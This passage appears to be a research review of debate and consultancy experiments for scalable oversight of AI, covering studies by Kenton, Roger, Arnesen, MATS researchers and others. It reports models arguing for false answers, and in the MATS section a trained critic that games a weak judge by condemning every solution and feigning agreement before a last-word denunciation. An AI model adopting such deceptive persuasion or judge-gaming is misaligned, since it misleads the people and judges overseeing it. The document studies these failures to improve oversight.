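Debate looks much better than consultancy. It led to higher accuracy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks, an advantage researchers had previously shown only on QuALITY. The paper's main text also calls consultancy significantly worse on the image questions, but an appendix describes them as an exception.

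The two comparisons disagree because a consultant who lies half the time can make a judge less accurate. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of questions correctly alone, but in consultancy it blindly follows the consultant on three questions in ten. The consultant is right on half of those, so the judge's accuracy falls to 71%. If the judge completely ignored a debate, its accuracy would stay at 80%, and debate would score nine points higher than consultancy without having helped the judge. This risk is smaller when the judge can't see the text, because its accuracy alone is already close to guessing and can't fall much further.

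Kenton and colleagues accepted that consultancy was probably a weak comparison for this reason. They also pointed out that on the hidden-text tasks every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the article. If judges do better on these tasks with a debate than unaided, that shows that debate conveys some of the missing information, though less than the article does.

On the closed tasks, they thought results from only two of the four judges were useful evidence about scalable oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Greenblatt had warned of this difficulty. Of the other two judges, GPT-3.5 gained from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not clearly gain. GPT-3.5's result would not be statistically significant after a correction for two comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.025. Kenton and colleagues'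 summary, "either small or no benefit", is fair.

This experiment is also close to the test Valentine had proposed a few months earlier. It used different models from the ones he had named, so the result does not strictly settle his prediction, but it is not what he had hoped for.

### Roger's open consultancy

Fabien Roger had already argued that researchers were comparing debate with the wrong alternative. In *Open consultancy* (March 2024), Roger proposed letting the expert choose which answer to defend, even if the expert might be scheming against its users. Training would reward the expert for convincing the judge, and after training, people would adopt whichever answer the expert chose.

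Open consultancy can work because an expert rewarded for being convincing should pick the side that is easier to argue. Suppose the best case for the true answer leaves a judge 70% convinced, and the best case for the false one leaves it 60% convinced. In ordinary consultancy, a judge who leans towards whatever it hears is right half the time. An open consultant is rewarded more for defending the true answer, so it always does, and anyone who adopts its choice is always right. If the false answer is easier to argue, the open consultant is always wrong, and ordinary consultancy does better, at 50%. Roger replied that if you knew you were in that situation, you should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

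Roger thought open consultancy could sometimes beat debate too. If true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average and judges react erratically, a judge who compares one argument from each side will be right only slightly more than half the time. The consultant cannot predict these reactions, so it does best by always arguing for the truth. Open consultancy also suits questions that need a long calculation. A debater with an assigned side may find that an honest calculation supports its opponent, while an open consultant can finish the calculation before choosing a side. He gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY, and 50% that one allowed to reason first would do so on GPQA.

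A researcher who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments replied that nobody had meant the 50% rule as a way to use AI in practice. The rule gives the judge no information at the start, which makes it easier to measure what the judge learns from each method. If a consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything. The researcher added that training through debate would also teach a model to choose the answer most likely to win, so open consultancy should be compared with "open" debate. Roger agreed that ordinary consultancy was a reasonable "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, but he still thought that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative.

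Akbir Khan, lead author of the hidden-text study, objected to Roger's model itself because it treated an argument's power to convince as fixed, when it depends on whether someone is there to answer the argument. Khan said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument alone, but would have to choose between them in a debate. Roger accepted that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable systems, because the interaction between arguments often matters, but he thought only experiments could show when debate would start to do better. He had already listed fixed convincingness among his unrealistic assumptions, so he and Khan mostly disagreed about how much it matters.

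### What happened when the expert could choose

Kenton and colleagues included a version of open consultancy that involved no training. They reused only those existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For "open debate", they took the existing debates and labelled the debater arguing for Gemini's direct answer as the protagonist. The debates did not change, so open debate had almost exactly the same accuracy as ordinary debate.

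The first published results contained an error. In the discussion under the team's post announcing the paper, Roger pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. In response, the team checked its code and found that it had selected transcripts using the weak judge's preferred answer instead of the consultant's. The correction raised weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy above their accuracy in open debate, to roughly what Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved on its own.

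In the corrected version, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. Judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. Open debate made them more sceptical. They did somewhat worse than in open consultancy when the stronger model had chosen correctly, but much better when it had chosen wrongly.

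Whether debate or open consultancy is more accurate overall depends on how often the stronger model is wrong. On the closed tasks, it was right about five times as often as it was wrong. For debate to come out ahead, each point of accuracy it loses on questions the model gets right must therefore be offset by a gain of more than five points on questions the model gets wrong. With the weaker judges, debate did not gain enough, and open consultancy was more accurate overall. The strongest judge did about equally well with both methods on closed and image questions. On hidden-text tasks, open consultancy was more accurate.

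Kenton and colleagues still preferred open debate as a source of training rewards. A judge who agrees with the consultant whether it is right or wrong will reward its mistakes as much as its correct answers, so training would reinforce both. This is a good reason to look beyond average accuracy, since people want oversight most when the stronger system is wrong. But the experiment involved no training, so it did not test this argument.

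The experiment also did not properly test Roger's proposal. His consultant would choose the side that training had taught it would convince the judge, whereas this one defended what it already believed. Roger was not surprised that judges failed to catch its errors. He saw open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to correct it. He most wanted to see whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible would still argue for what it thought was true. The team said it was also interested in a "fully open debate" in which both debaters could choose the same answer, as Irving and colleagues had allowed in 2018.

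### Why the debates helped so little

Using three rounds of debate instead of one made no significant difference, though more rounds should help if debate works through replies and rebuttals. Letting one debater see the other's speech before answering also made no significant difference. Choosing the best of four drafts made the debaters more persuasive but did not clearly make judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues called the findings on rounds and drafts "mildly negative" for debate as a training method, since choosing among drafts is a substitute for training that takes less compute.

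To study persuasiveness further, the team had five debaters of different strengths face each other with one opening argument each, used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Every debater won more often when defending the correct answer, which supports the idea that truth has an advantage. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew with the debater's skill, but here it grew slightly on hidden-text tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on the hidden-text tasks but hardly varied on the closed tasks, where the debaters' ratings also differed less. The team suggested that a judge relies more on debaters when they have information it cannot get elsewhere.

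Kenton and colleagues thought the way developers train models might put debate at a disadvantage. Models learn mostly from examples in which someone asks a question and expects an answer, and developers choose training methods partly by their scores on such questions. Judging a debate is a less familiar task, and the team suspected that debate would beat the unaided judge if judges had some training in it. The debaters had no training for their task either and were only following instructions. As in the earlier studies, their training in honesty may also have made them bad at lying.

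The team reviewed 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and the results give the first explanation some support. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, even though the honest debater had often pointed out the real flaw in the dishonest argument. In half of the 12 debates from TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to find a reading that favoured its answer. Only three of the 24 failures came from the honest debater arguing poorly.

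Training might therefore help a judge that already has the necessary ability, as Gemini 1.5 Pro presumably did. It is less obvious that training would help a judge that cannot follow the reasoning at all, which is the situation debate is meant for. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding did not help and sometimes made them worse. Kenton and colleagues guessed that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

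### The reception

Roger liked that the team gave equal weight to its good results with hidden texts and its poor results without them. The team said it was still optimistic. It considered debate more promising than consultancy and thought the next step was to train debaters and judges. In the discussion, it explained that it used weak models as judges because they made research faster, and that it imagined people would be the judges when aligning a real system.

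The longest exchange under the post was about whether anyone should be doing this research. One critic feared that it would produce a method that seemed to work, and that the method would fail catastrophically after developers had taken risks because they trusted it. A defender of the work replied that the same argument would count against most safety research in any field. As far as the defender knew, people did not worry much about reckless driving before they put seat belts in cars, and seat belts still saved lives. The critic thought AI was too different for us to learn much from such comparisons, and preferred research that assumes the worst case because it seemed more likely to expose fundamental problems. The defender doubted that stronger safety measures were realistic enough to justify giving up the weaker ones.

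They did not reach agreement, and their dispute had almost nothing to do with the experiment's numbers. A larger benefit on GPQA would not reassure someone who worries about false confidence, and might alarm them more.

### Debates about school arithmetic

Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa soon repeated part of the experiment on a smaller scale with different models. They generated wrong answers, with supporting proofs, to 100 GSM8K problems. Seven models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued over the answers in single-round debates judged by Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

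Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently outperform an unaided judge. Judges were not more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. These results match those of Kenton and colleagues on closed tasks, though debaters cannot answer their opponents in a single round.

The debaters' rankings suggest why persuasiveness failed to predict accuracy. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, while both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last. As a judge, Llama 2 7B put the larger Llama 2 13B first. Even GPT-4o ranked itself only fifth and put the much weaker GPT-3.5 first. Winning apparently depended a good deal on matching the judge's preferences, so a debater trained to win might learn to imitate the judge's style before it learned to do arithmetic.

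### A wider gap

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They modelled oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measured how skill at four such games, including debate, rises with a model's general ability. They then considered a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Across a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% in the other three games. The estimates were lower for stronger systems.

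Debate did best of the four, but it failed almost half of the time, which would make it a poor safeguard. The two players here were mismatched. Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid this kind of mismatch, and it had already made judges less accurate in Radhakrishnan's experiments.

### Letting the experts change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether experts should argue for fixed positions at all when the judge is weak. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Each pair answered difficult questions from GPQA and two similar collections, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one of them was right, so they did not have to assign either model a wrong answer to defend. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini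 and Gemma 3 4B, were the judges.

In the debates, each expert defended its original answer for five turns. In "disagreement resolution", the experts instead looked for the particular premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge then read the discussion and gave a verdict. In another condition, the judge read five turns of argument from each expert, written without seeing the other's. The average percentages of correct verdicts were:

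| Experts | Unaided judge | Independent arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Overall | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of experts, questions and judge. Its advantage was statistically significant in eight of them.

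Judges scored almost 30 points higher with debate than unaided, but they also had an easier choice. The unaided judge had to choose from all the available answers, while the experts had narrowed the choice to two, one of them correct. Judges who saw a debate did no better than if they had tossed a coin between those two. Debate also did worse than independent arguments in eight of the twelve combinations. The judges could make some use of two separate explanations, but on average they were less accurate when the experts attacked each other.

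This is worse for debate than anything in Kenton and colleagues' results, and the judges' weakness probably explains much of it. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strengths using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Those figures come from only one pair of experts, but they are consistent with Valentine's account of the hidden-text debates, in which stronger judges gained more.

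The success of disagreement resolution had little to do with judging. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted their answer almost every time, even when that answer was wrong. Trusting the better expert of each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than disagreement resolution achieved, but that requires knowing which expert is better. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the experts generally followed instructions and reasoned reliably. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate for cases where nobody can assume that, and a judge that accepts whatever two experts agree on has no protection if both are willing to mislead it.

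## Training models on debate: experiments from 2024 to 2026

Most of the debaters so far were people or models that researchers had told to argue, but the 2018 proposal is about what debaters learn when training rewards them for winning. A prompted debate cannot show which lies a model would discover if they helped it win, or whether a model free to choose its answer would settle on the true one. Choosing the best of several drafts is closer to training, but it can only select arguments the model already writes fairly often, while training can teach the model arguments it would almost never have written.

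In experiments with Claude 2, Anthropic had trained debaters by reinforcement learning but had not found that better debaters made judges clearly more accurate (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*).

### Small debaters trained by self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges were more accurate when the models were trained to win debates. They worked at New York University, where Michael had led the 2023 study with human debaters. As in that study, they used hard QuALITY questions, hid the stories from the judge and assigned each debater a side. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

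The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, adapted to read a whole story at once. They were first trained to imitate 564 speeches by the university's human debaters and 2,010 by Khan and colleagues' strongest GPT-4-Turbo debater. They were then trained by debating themselves, using a method based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely.

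To produce such pairs, one debater wrote two versions of its opening, which split the debate into two branches. In each branch it then wrote two versions of its second speech. The judge read all four resulting transcripts and said how confident it was in that debater's answer. A second speech got the confidence from its own transcript, and an opening got the average over the two transcripts that contained it. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches earned confidences r₀ and r₁, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

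P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁)))

If one speech left the judge 80% confident and the other left the judge 60% confident, the target for the first was about 80%. A lead of only two percentage points gave a target of about 53%, so the model learned little from near-ties.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though they were right only half the time. The team corrected this by training it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, about a tenth of which were wrong. The team did not use the answer key to reward the debaters or train the judge. This is closer to how debate would have to work in practice than Anthropic's setup, in which the judge learned from known answers.

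Training made the debaters much better at winning. Against the other saved versions of the model, the starting version won 31% of debates and the final one won 67%. When copies of the same version debated each other on 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the final version than with the starting one (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time at the end, but its accuracy did not improve. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described debate as the only tested method in which training significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

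Four points is a modest gain, but it comes from the step the 2018 proposal depends on. The judge was wrong often enough to give the debaters many chances to learn deception, but over two rounds of training they became more useful to it instead.

### What the opponent contributed

The study also had better comparisons than any earlier one. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge assessed two consultants separately, one arguing for each answer, and the team averaged the results. In "double" consultancy, the judge read both consultants together, as in a debate where neither side has seen the other's arguments.

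Arnesen and colleagues separated the questions by difficulty. They asked the debate model, before its self-play training, which answer it would rather defend, and called a question hard if it picked the wrong one, which happened 34% of the time. The judge's accuracy, in percentages, was:

| Condition | All questions | Easier questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |
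| Ensembled consultancy | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Double consultancy | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Debate scored nine points higher than single consultancy, and double consultancy closed seven points of that gap. Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Debate's remaining lead over double consultancy was almost entirely on the hard questions, where it was 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. Oversight matters most on hard questions, but there were only about 150 of them.

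The team trained another set of debaters to give only one speech, with no chance for refutation. The judge was as accurate after their debates as after two-turn debates, so the second-turn speeches do not explain the gap. In one published two-turn debate about why a family is travelling through space, both second speeches begin by accusing the opponent of misinterpreting a character's words, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that such apparent refutations affected verdicts.

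A one-turn debate gives the judge the same arrangement of speeches as double consultancy, but the speakers learned different things in training. Debaters trained for a judge who would also read the other side, and by the end they quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants trained alone and quoted 70% fewer words, though that trend was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of what they quoted was repeated from the first. The debaters' new skills also carried over to a different judge, while consultants had apparently learned what the original judge liked. Debaters' win rates before an untrained GPT-4o had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates before the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

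An opponent can therefore improve training without refuting anything, because unsupported claims look worse next to a well-supported case. The 2018 paper did not emphasise this benefit. But the experiment does not support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Llama 3 8B may be bad at refutation, since it is far weaker than the GPT-4-Turbo judge and had more information only because it could read the story. Or refutation may add little once both sides have produced their best quotations.

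The contrast with consultancy is less clear in the one-turn trials, where judges also tended to do better with stronger consultants, although the trend was not statistically significant. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, none of these trials could show whether a trained debater would choose to tell the truth.

### Letting the trained model choose its answer

Two researchers in MATS, a mentorship programme for work on AI safety, took up that question in 2026. One debater, the proposer, solved a mathematics problem, and the other, the critic, attacked the solution. A judge then decided whether to accept it. The proposer was free to give any answer. The researchers counted the training as successful if the proposer's answers became more accurate, which is what matters if people will eventually use the trained system without debates.

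The problems were the harder ones from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The researchers compared two forms of debate, one with a single critique and one in which the proposer replied and the critic spoke last. They also trained a proposer with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and another rewarded for matching the answer key, which they expected to do best.

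The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every case, and both forms of debate scored between the two comparison methods, as the researchers had predicted. When Qwen3-30B replaced Llama as the judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish, because this judge recognised correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates before the Llama judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution emphatically, correct or not. It also learned to say at first that a solution looked right, then denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics fooled the stronger judge too, but more slowly.

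The proposer kept improving even under a judge like this. The training method compared each solution with others the model had written for the same problem, so a solution could earn a relatively good reward even if the judge was likely to reject it. If correct solutions still survived the critic's attacks slightly more often than wrong ones, the proposer would learn to produce more of them. Training here improved the proposer's answers without making the debates themselves trustworthy.

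The evidence is preliminary. The published comparison used one random seed, so chance variation between training runs could have affected how the methods ranked. The researchers acknowledged that they had hoped for a positive result and had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. They also suspected that their rules caused the critic's behaviour, since it always gained when a solution was rejected and it had the last word.

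The MATS researchers believed that nobody had previously published an experiment that trained language-model debaters that could choose their position. Anthropic's 2023 runs do not contradict this, because Anthropic assigned the sides, as Arnesen and colleagues did. Earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research had claimed that nobody had published work using reinforcement learning to train language-model debaters with a weak judge. Anthropic's runs are an exception if a judge counts as weak because it cannot see the text, but not if a weak judge has to be a less capable model.

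A closer rival is *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models in the prover-estimator game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had designed this game to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, the estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover picks one to examine further, ideally where the estimator is most mistaken. This continues until a claim is simple enough to check. In this experiment, the first claim was about an answer that either a base model had proposed or the researchers had drawn from the available options. Because the trained prover did not choose that answer, this experiment does not contradict the MATS researchers' claim either.

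This holds for only half of their own game, because the proposer could choose what to defend but the critic always had an incentive to attack. When the solution was correct, the critic could win only by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues had wanted a game in which nobody is forced to lie, and this one still did not quite achieve that.

Guan and Hou reported a clear failure on QuALITY questions, where their models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into behaviour that conveyed nothing useful. They concluded that a game can reward honesty in theory without ordinary training finding the honest strategy, as Lechner and colleagues had warned. They also argued that lack of scale did not fully explain the failure. That is difficult to accept on this evidence, because their debaters started from a model with only one billion parameters, before training the estimator sometimes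 failed to state a valid probability, and the prover received at most 20 updates.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that includes one of the MATS project's mentors, then studied which parts of the game affected the results, without training any models. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some trials, 20 replies to each critique, and had a weaker judge score the results. It could then calculate what would happen if the proposer used the best of several solutions, or the critic used the best of several critiques, without running a new experiment each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater and an open Qwen model was the main judge.

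On a set of programming problems, choosing solutions to please the judge made them more persuasive but less accurate. With a critic added, accuracy instead rose as the proposer became more persuasive. Critics also helped with formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

An ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one selected for its success in getting solutions rejected, and the difference was not significant. If that is also true in training, developers could train a proposer against a fixed critic and avoid much of the trouble the MATS researchers had with their critic. But then debate's benefits would not come from self-play, in which both sides keep improving together.

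The main results came from only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment said these results could not settle whether a stronger critic helps. The proposer may not have been under enough pressure to outwit the ordinary critic. Picking from 50 critiques also cannot reproduce what happened in the MATS experiment, where the critic gradually learned a trick that worked on almost every question.

### Measuring what the judge rewards

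In the experiments above, Arnesen and colleagues measured how often the judge was right, while the MATS researchers measured how often the proposer was right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, who had earlier run debates about school arithmetic, argued for a third measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025). They thought an oversight method should be scored by how much more a model gains from telling the truth than from lying.

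Let p⊤ be the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and let p⊥ be the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that one instead. The "agent score difference" is

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a truthful model's answer and 0.6 to a lying model's answer, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. An easily persuaded judge might give each answer 90% after a model defends it.

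The measure can disagree with accuracy when the model chooses its own side. Suppose a model defends the true answer on nine questions out of ten. A judge who believes everything it says will give the right answer an average probability of 90%. But p⊤ and p⊥ are both 1, so the score difference is zero, and the model would earn just as much by lying. A more sceptical judge might give the true answer 70% when the model defends it, and the false answer 40% when the model defends that. With the same model, this judge gives the right answer an average probability of

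0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69

This judge is 21 points less accurate by this measure, but its score difference is about 0.56. It would be better for training because it gives the model a reason to be honest. The trusting judge is accurate only because the model happens to be honest already. Kenton and colleagues' comparison between debate and open consultancy had the same problem.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues went further and said that earlier studies had used an incorrect comparison between debate and ordinary consultancy. Here their objection is weaker. In ordinary consultancy, the consultant defends each answer half of the time, so the average probability the judge gives the right answer is

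½p⊤ + ½(1 − p⊥) = ½ + ½(p⊤ − p⊥)

This already measures how much more the judge believes the truth than a lie. In a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, p⊥ is 1 − p⊤, and the same formula works. Using logarithms instead of probabilities can change the size of a difference, but accuracy measured this way still reflects the reward for honesty when the experimenter assigns the sides.

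In their own experiment, the team replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score to avoid infinite values. As printed, that score simplifies to 2(p⊤ − p⊥), which makes it possible to translate the results back into the average probability that the judge would give the right answer if sides were assigned at random:

| Method | Score difference | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
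| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the debaters were two Claude models and DeepSeek-V3. They argued about 100 problems from GSM8K, and some of the Claude debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate did best, but only three to five points better than no help, while consultancy did much worse than no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues thought that questioning a consultant makes a judge easier to manipulate, because a single argument without questions did not have this effect.

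Debaters who were better at persuading the judge created a larger reward for honesty, as Khan and colleagues' findings would suggest. But this trend was steeper when the judge read one argument from a single model, so it was not an advantage specific to debate in this experiment.

The score difference is closer to the 2018 claim than accuracy is, because it measures what training would encourage. It still cannot replace training. The researchers had to tell models to argue for false answers, and they assumed that this reasonably imitated a deceptive model. In the MATS experiment, a measurement taken before training would have included the critic's original arguments but not the tactics it later learned.

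### Labels for a stronger model's answers

The remaining study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), tested whether debate makes the labels used as rewards more accurate. During training, a judge labels a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect, and each wrong label teaches the model something false about what people want. Elasky and Nakasako had published mostly negative results three months earlier.

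In the February experiments, Elasky and Nakasako let each debater produce its own answer, and the judge could accept both answers, one or neither. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. In consultancy, the models also chose their own answers but did not respond to anyone.

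Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won in one. Judges usually did as well or better when they saw only the answers. They had particular trouble when both debaters were wrong. On programming tasks for which both of GPT-5-mini's solutions were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought that the judge saw two confident programmers answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

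Studies that assign each debater a side cannot detect this problem, because one of the two answers is always correct. A real system and its copy could easily make the same mistake, and a judge who feels obliged to pick a winner would then reward it.

One hopeful sign for debate came from having each debater use the best of four speeches. In GPT-5-mini's debates about a single proposed solution to a grid puzzle, this raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that training might similarly help debate, but called this speculative. The same technique slightly favoured consultancy in comparable experiments on programming problems.

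The May paper changed most of the experiment. Only one model now proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The experiment used stronger models, harder puzzles and a different set of programming problems. The judge only had to label the proposed answer. In the first comparison condition, the judge saw only the answer. In the second, a form of open consultancy, the model that had written the answer also defended it.

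Elasky and colleagues also changed the measure to macro-F1, because a judge can achieve high accuracy by approving everything if most answers are correct. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on the "correct" and "incorrect" labels and averages the two scores. Each score combines the share of answers of that type that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it uses the label. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

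On the original five pairs of models, debate beat consultancy on three and made no significant difference on two. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June, added three tests on mathematics. The macro-F1 scores for all eight were:

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critique only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
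| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
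| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The post counts five successes for debate by comparing it with consultancy. A developer could also have the judge read only the answer, which takes less compute. Debate had a sizeable advantage over that alternative in four of the five cases. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because consultancy had made the judge worse.

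The four remaining gains range from 5 to 19 points, and none depends on hiding a text from the judge. Three of them are large, unlike the small effects in Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks. In the three successful cases in the May paper, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, it reduced the rate of such approvals by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which judges rejected correct answers stayed almost the same. The size of one gain depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on programming fell from 14 points to about 7.

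Full debates did no better than a single critique. In the May paper's successful cases, the judge reached the same verdict with or without the later speeches at least 94% of the time. The exchange of arguments again did not measurably improve the labels, although Elasky and colleagues pointed out that it might still be useful during training.

### Why debate failed for some pairs

Elasky and colleagues proposed that for debate to help, the critic must be better at recognising wrong answers than a judge working alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In both cases where debate failed on programming tasks, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Reviews of sampled transcripts also suggested that judges did less checking when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached correct verdicts, it checked the solution itself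 in 67% to 82% of consultancy cases but 16% to 31% of debate cases.

The first condition is useful because developers can test it before they rely on debate, at least where they already know some of the answers. But the researchers identified it after seeing only five pairs, and neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters.

Elasky and colleagues' later analysis also suggests that the successful judges were less careful than they had seemed. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right, but in 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because the second group contained harder problems. Even so, they concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check the solution themselves.

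A judge who adopts the view of a better-informed critic will become more accurate, as long as the critic is trying to be right. Here the critic had no reason to do anything else, because it could agree with the proposer and was not rewarded for winning. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments wrote that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and that research on scalable oversight should test models that are really working against each other. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges approve more answers.

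The researchers answered the statistical worry well. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, they calculated that random judges with the same approval rates would differ by only about one point, far less than the observed gap. Ordinary accuracy also improved significantly, by 2.5 to 10.9 points, in all five cases they had counted as successes. On the larger question, they agreed that their debates were not adversarial. Kenton had advised them to let the critic choose its side, thinking this would make the comparison with open consultancy fairer. They planned to use reinforcement learning on both this game and the zero-sum version.

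## Human judges who already hold a belief: experiments of 2025 and 2026

Judges have no prior opinion to overcome when a debate is about an obscure story, such as one over a character's motives in spy fiction. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about a harder case, in which one debater, Alice, opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and the reply from her opponent, Bob, may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Psychologists call it "belief bias" when people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion instead of by its logic.

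The 2018 paper suggested several remedies. A majority vote among randomly chosen judges might be more reliable than one person's verdict, and if tests could identify the better judges, their votes could count for more. Different instructions, teaching or practice might also help. If none of these worked, it could be enough to know which questions people cannot judge. The paper also warned that skilled debaters would learn to exploit a judge's biases, which would do harm if biases are easier to strengthen than to weaken.

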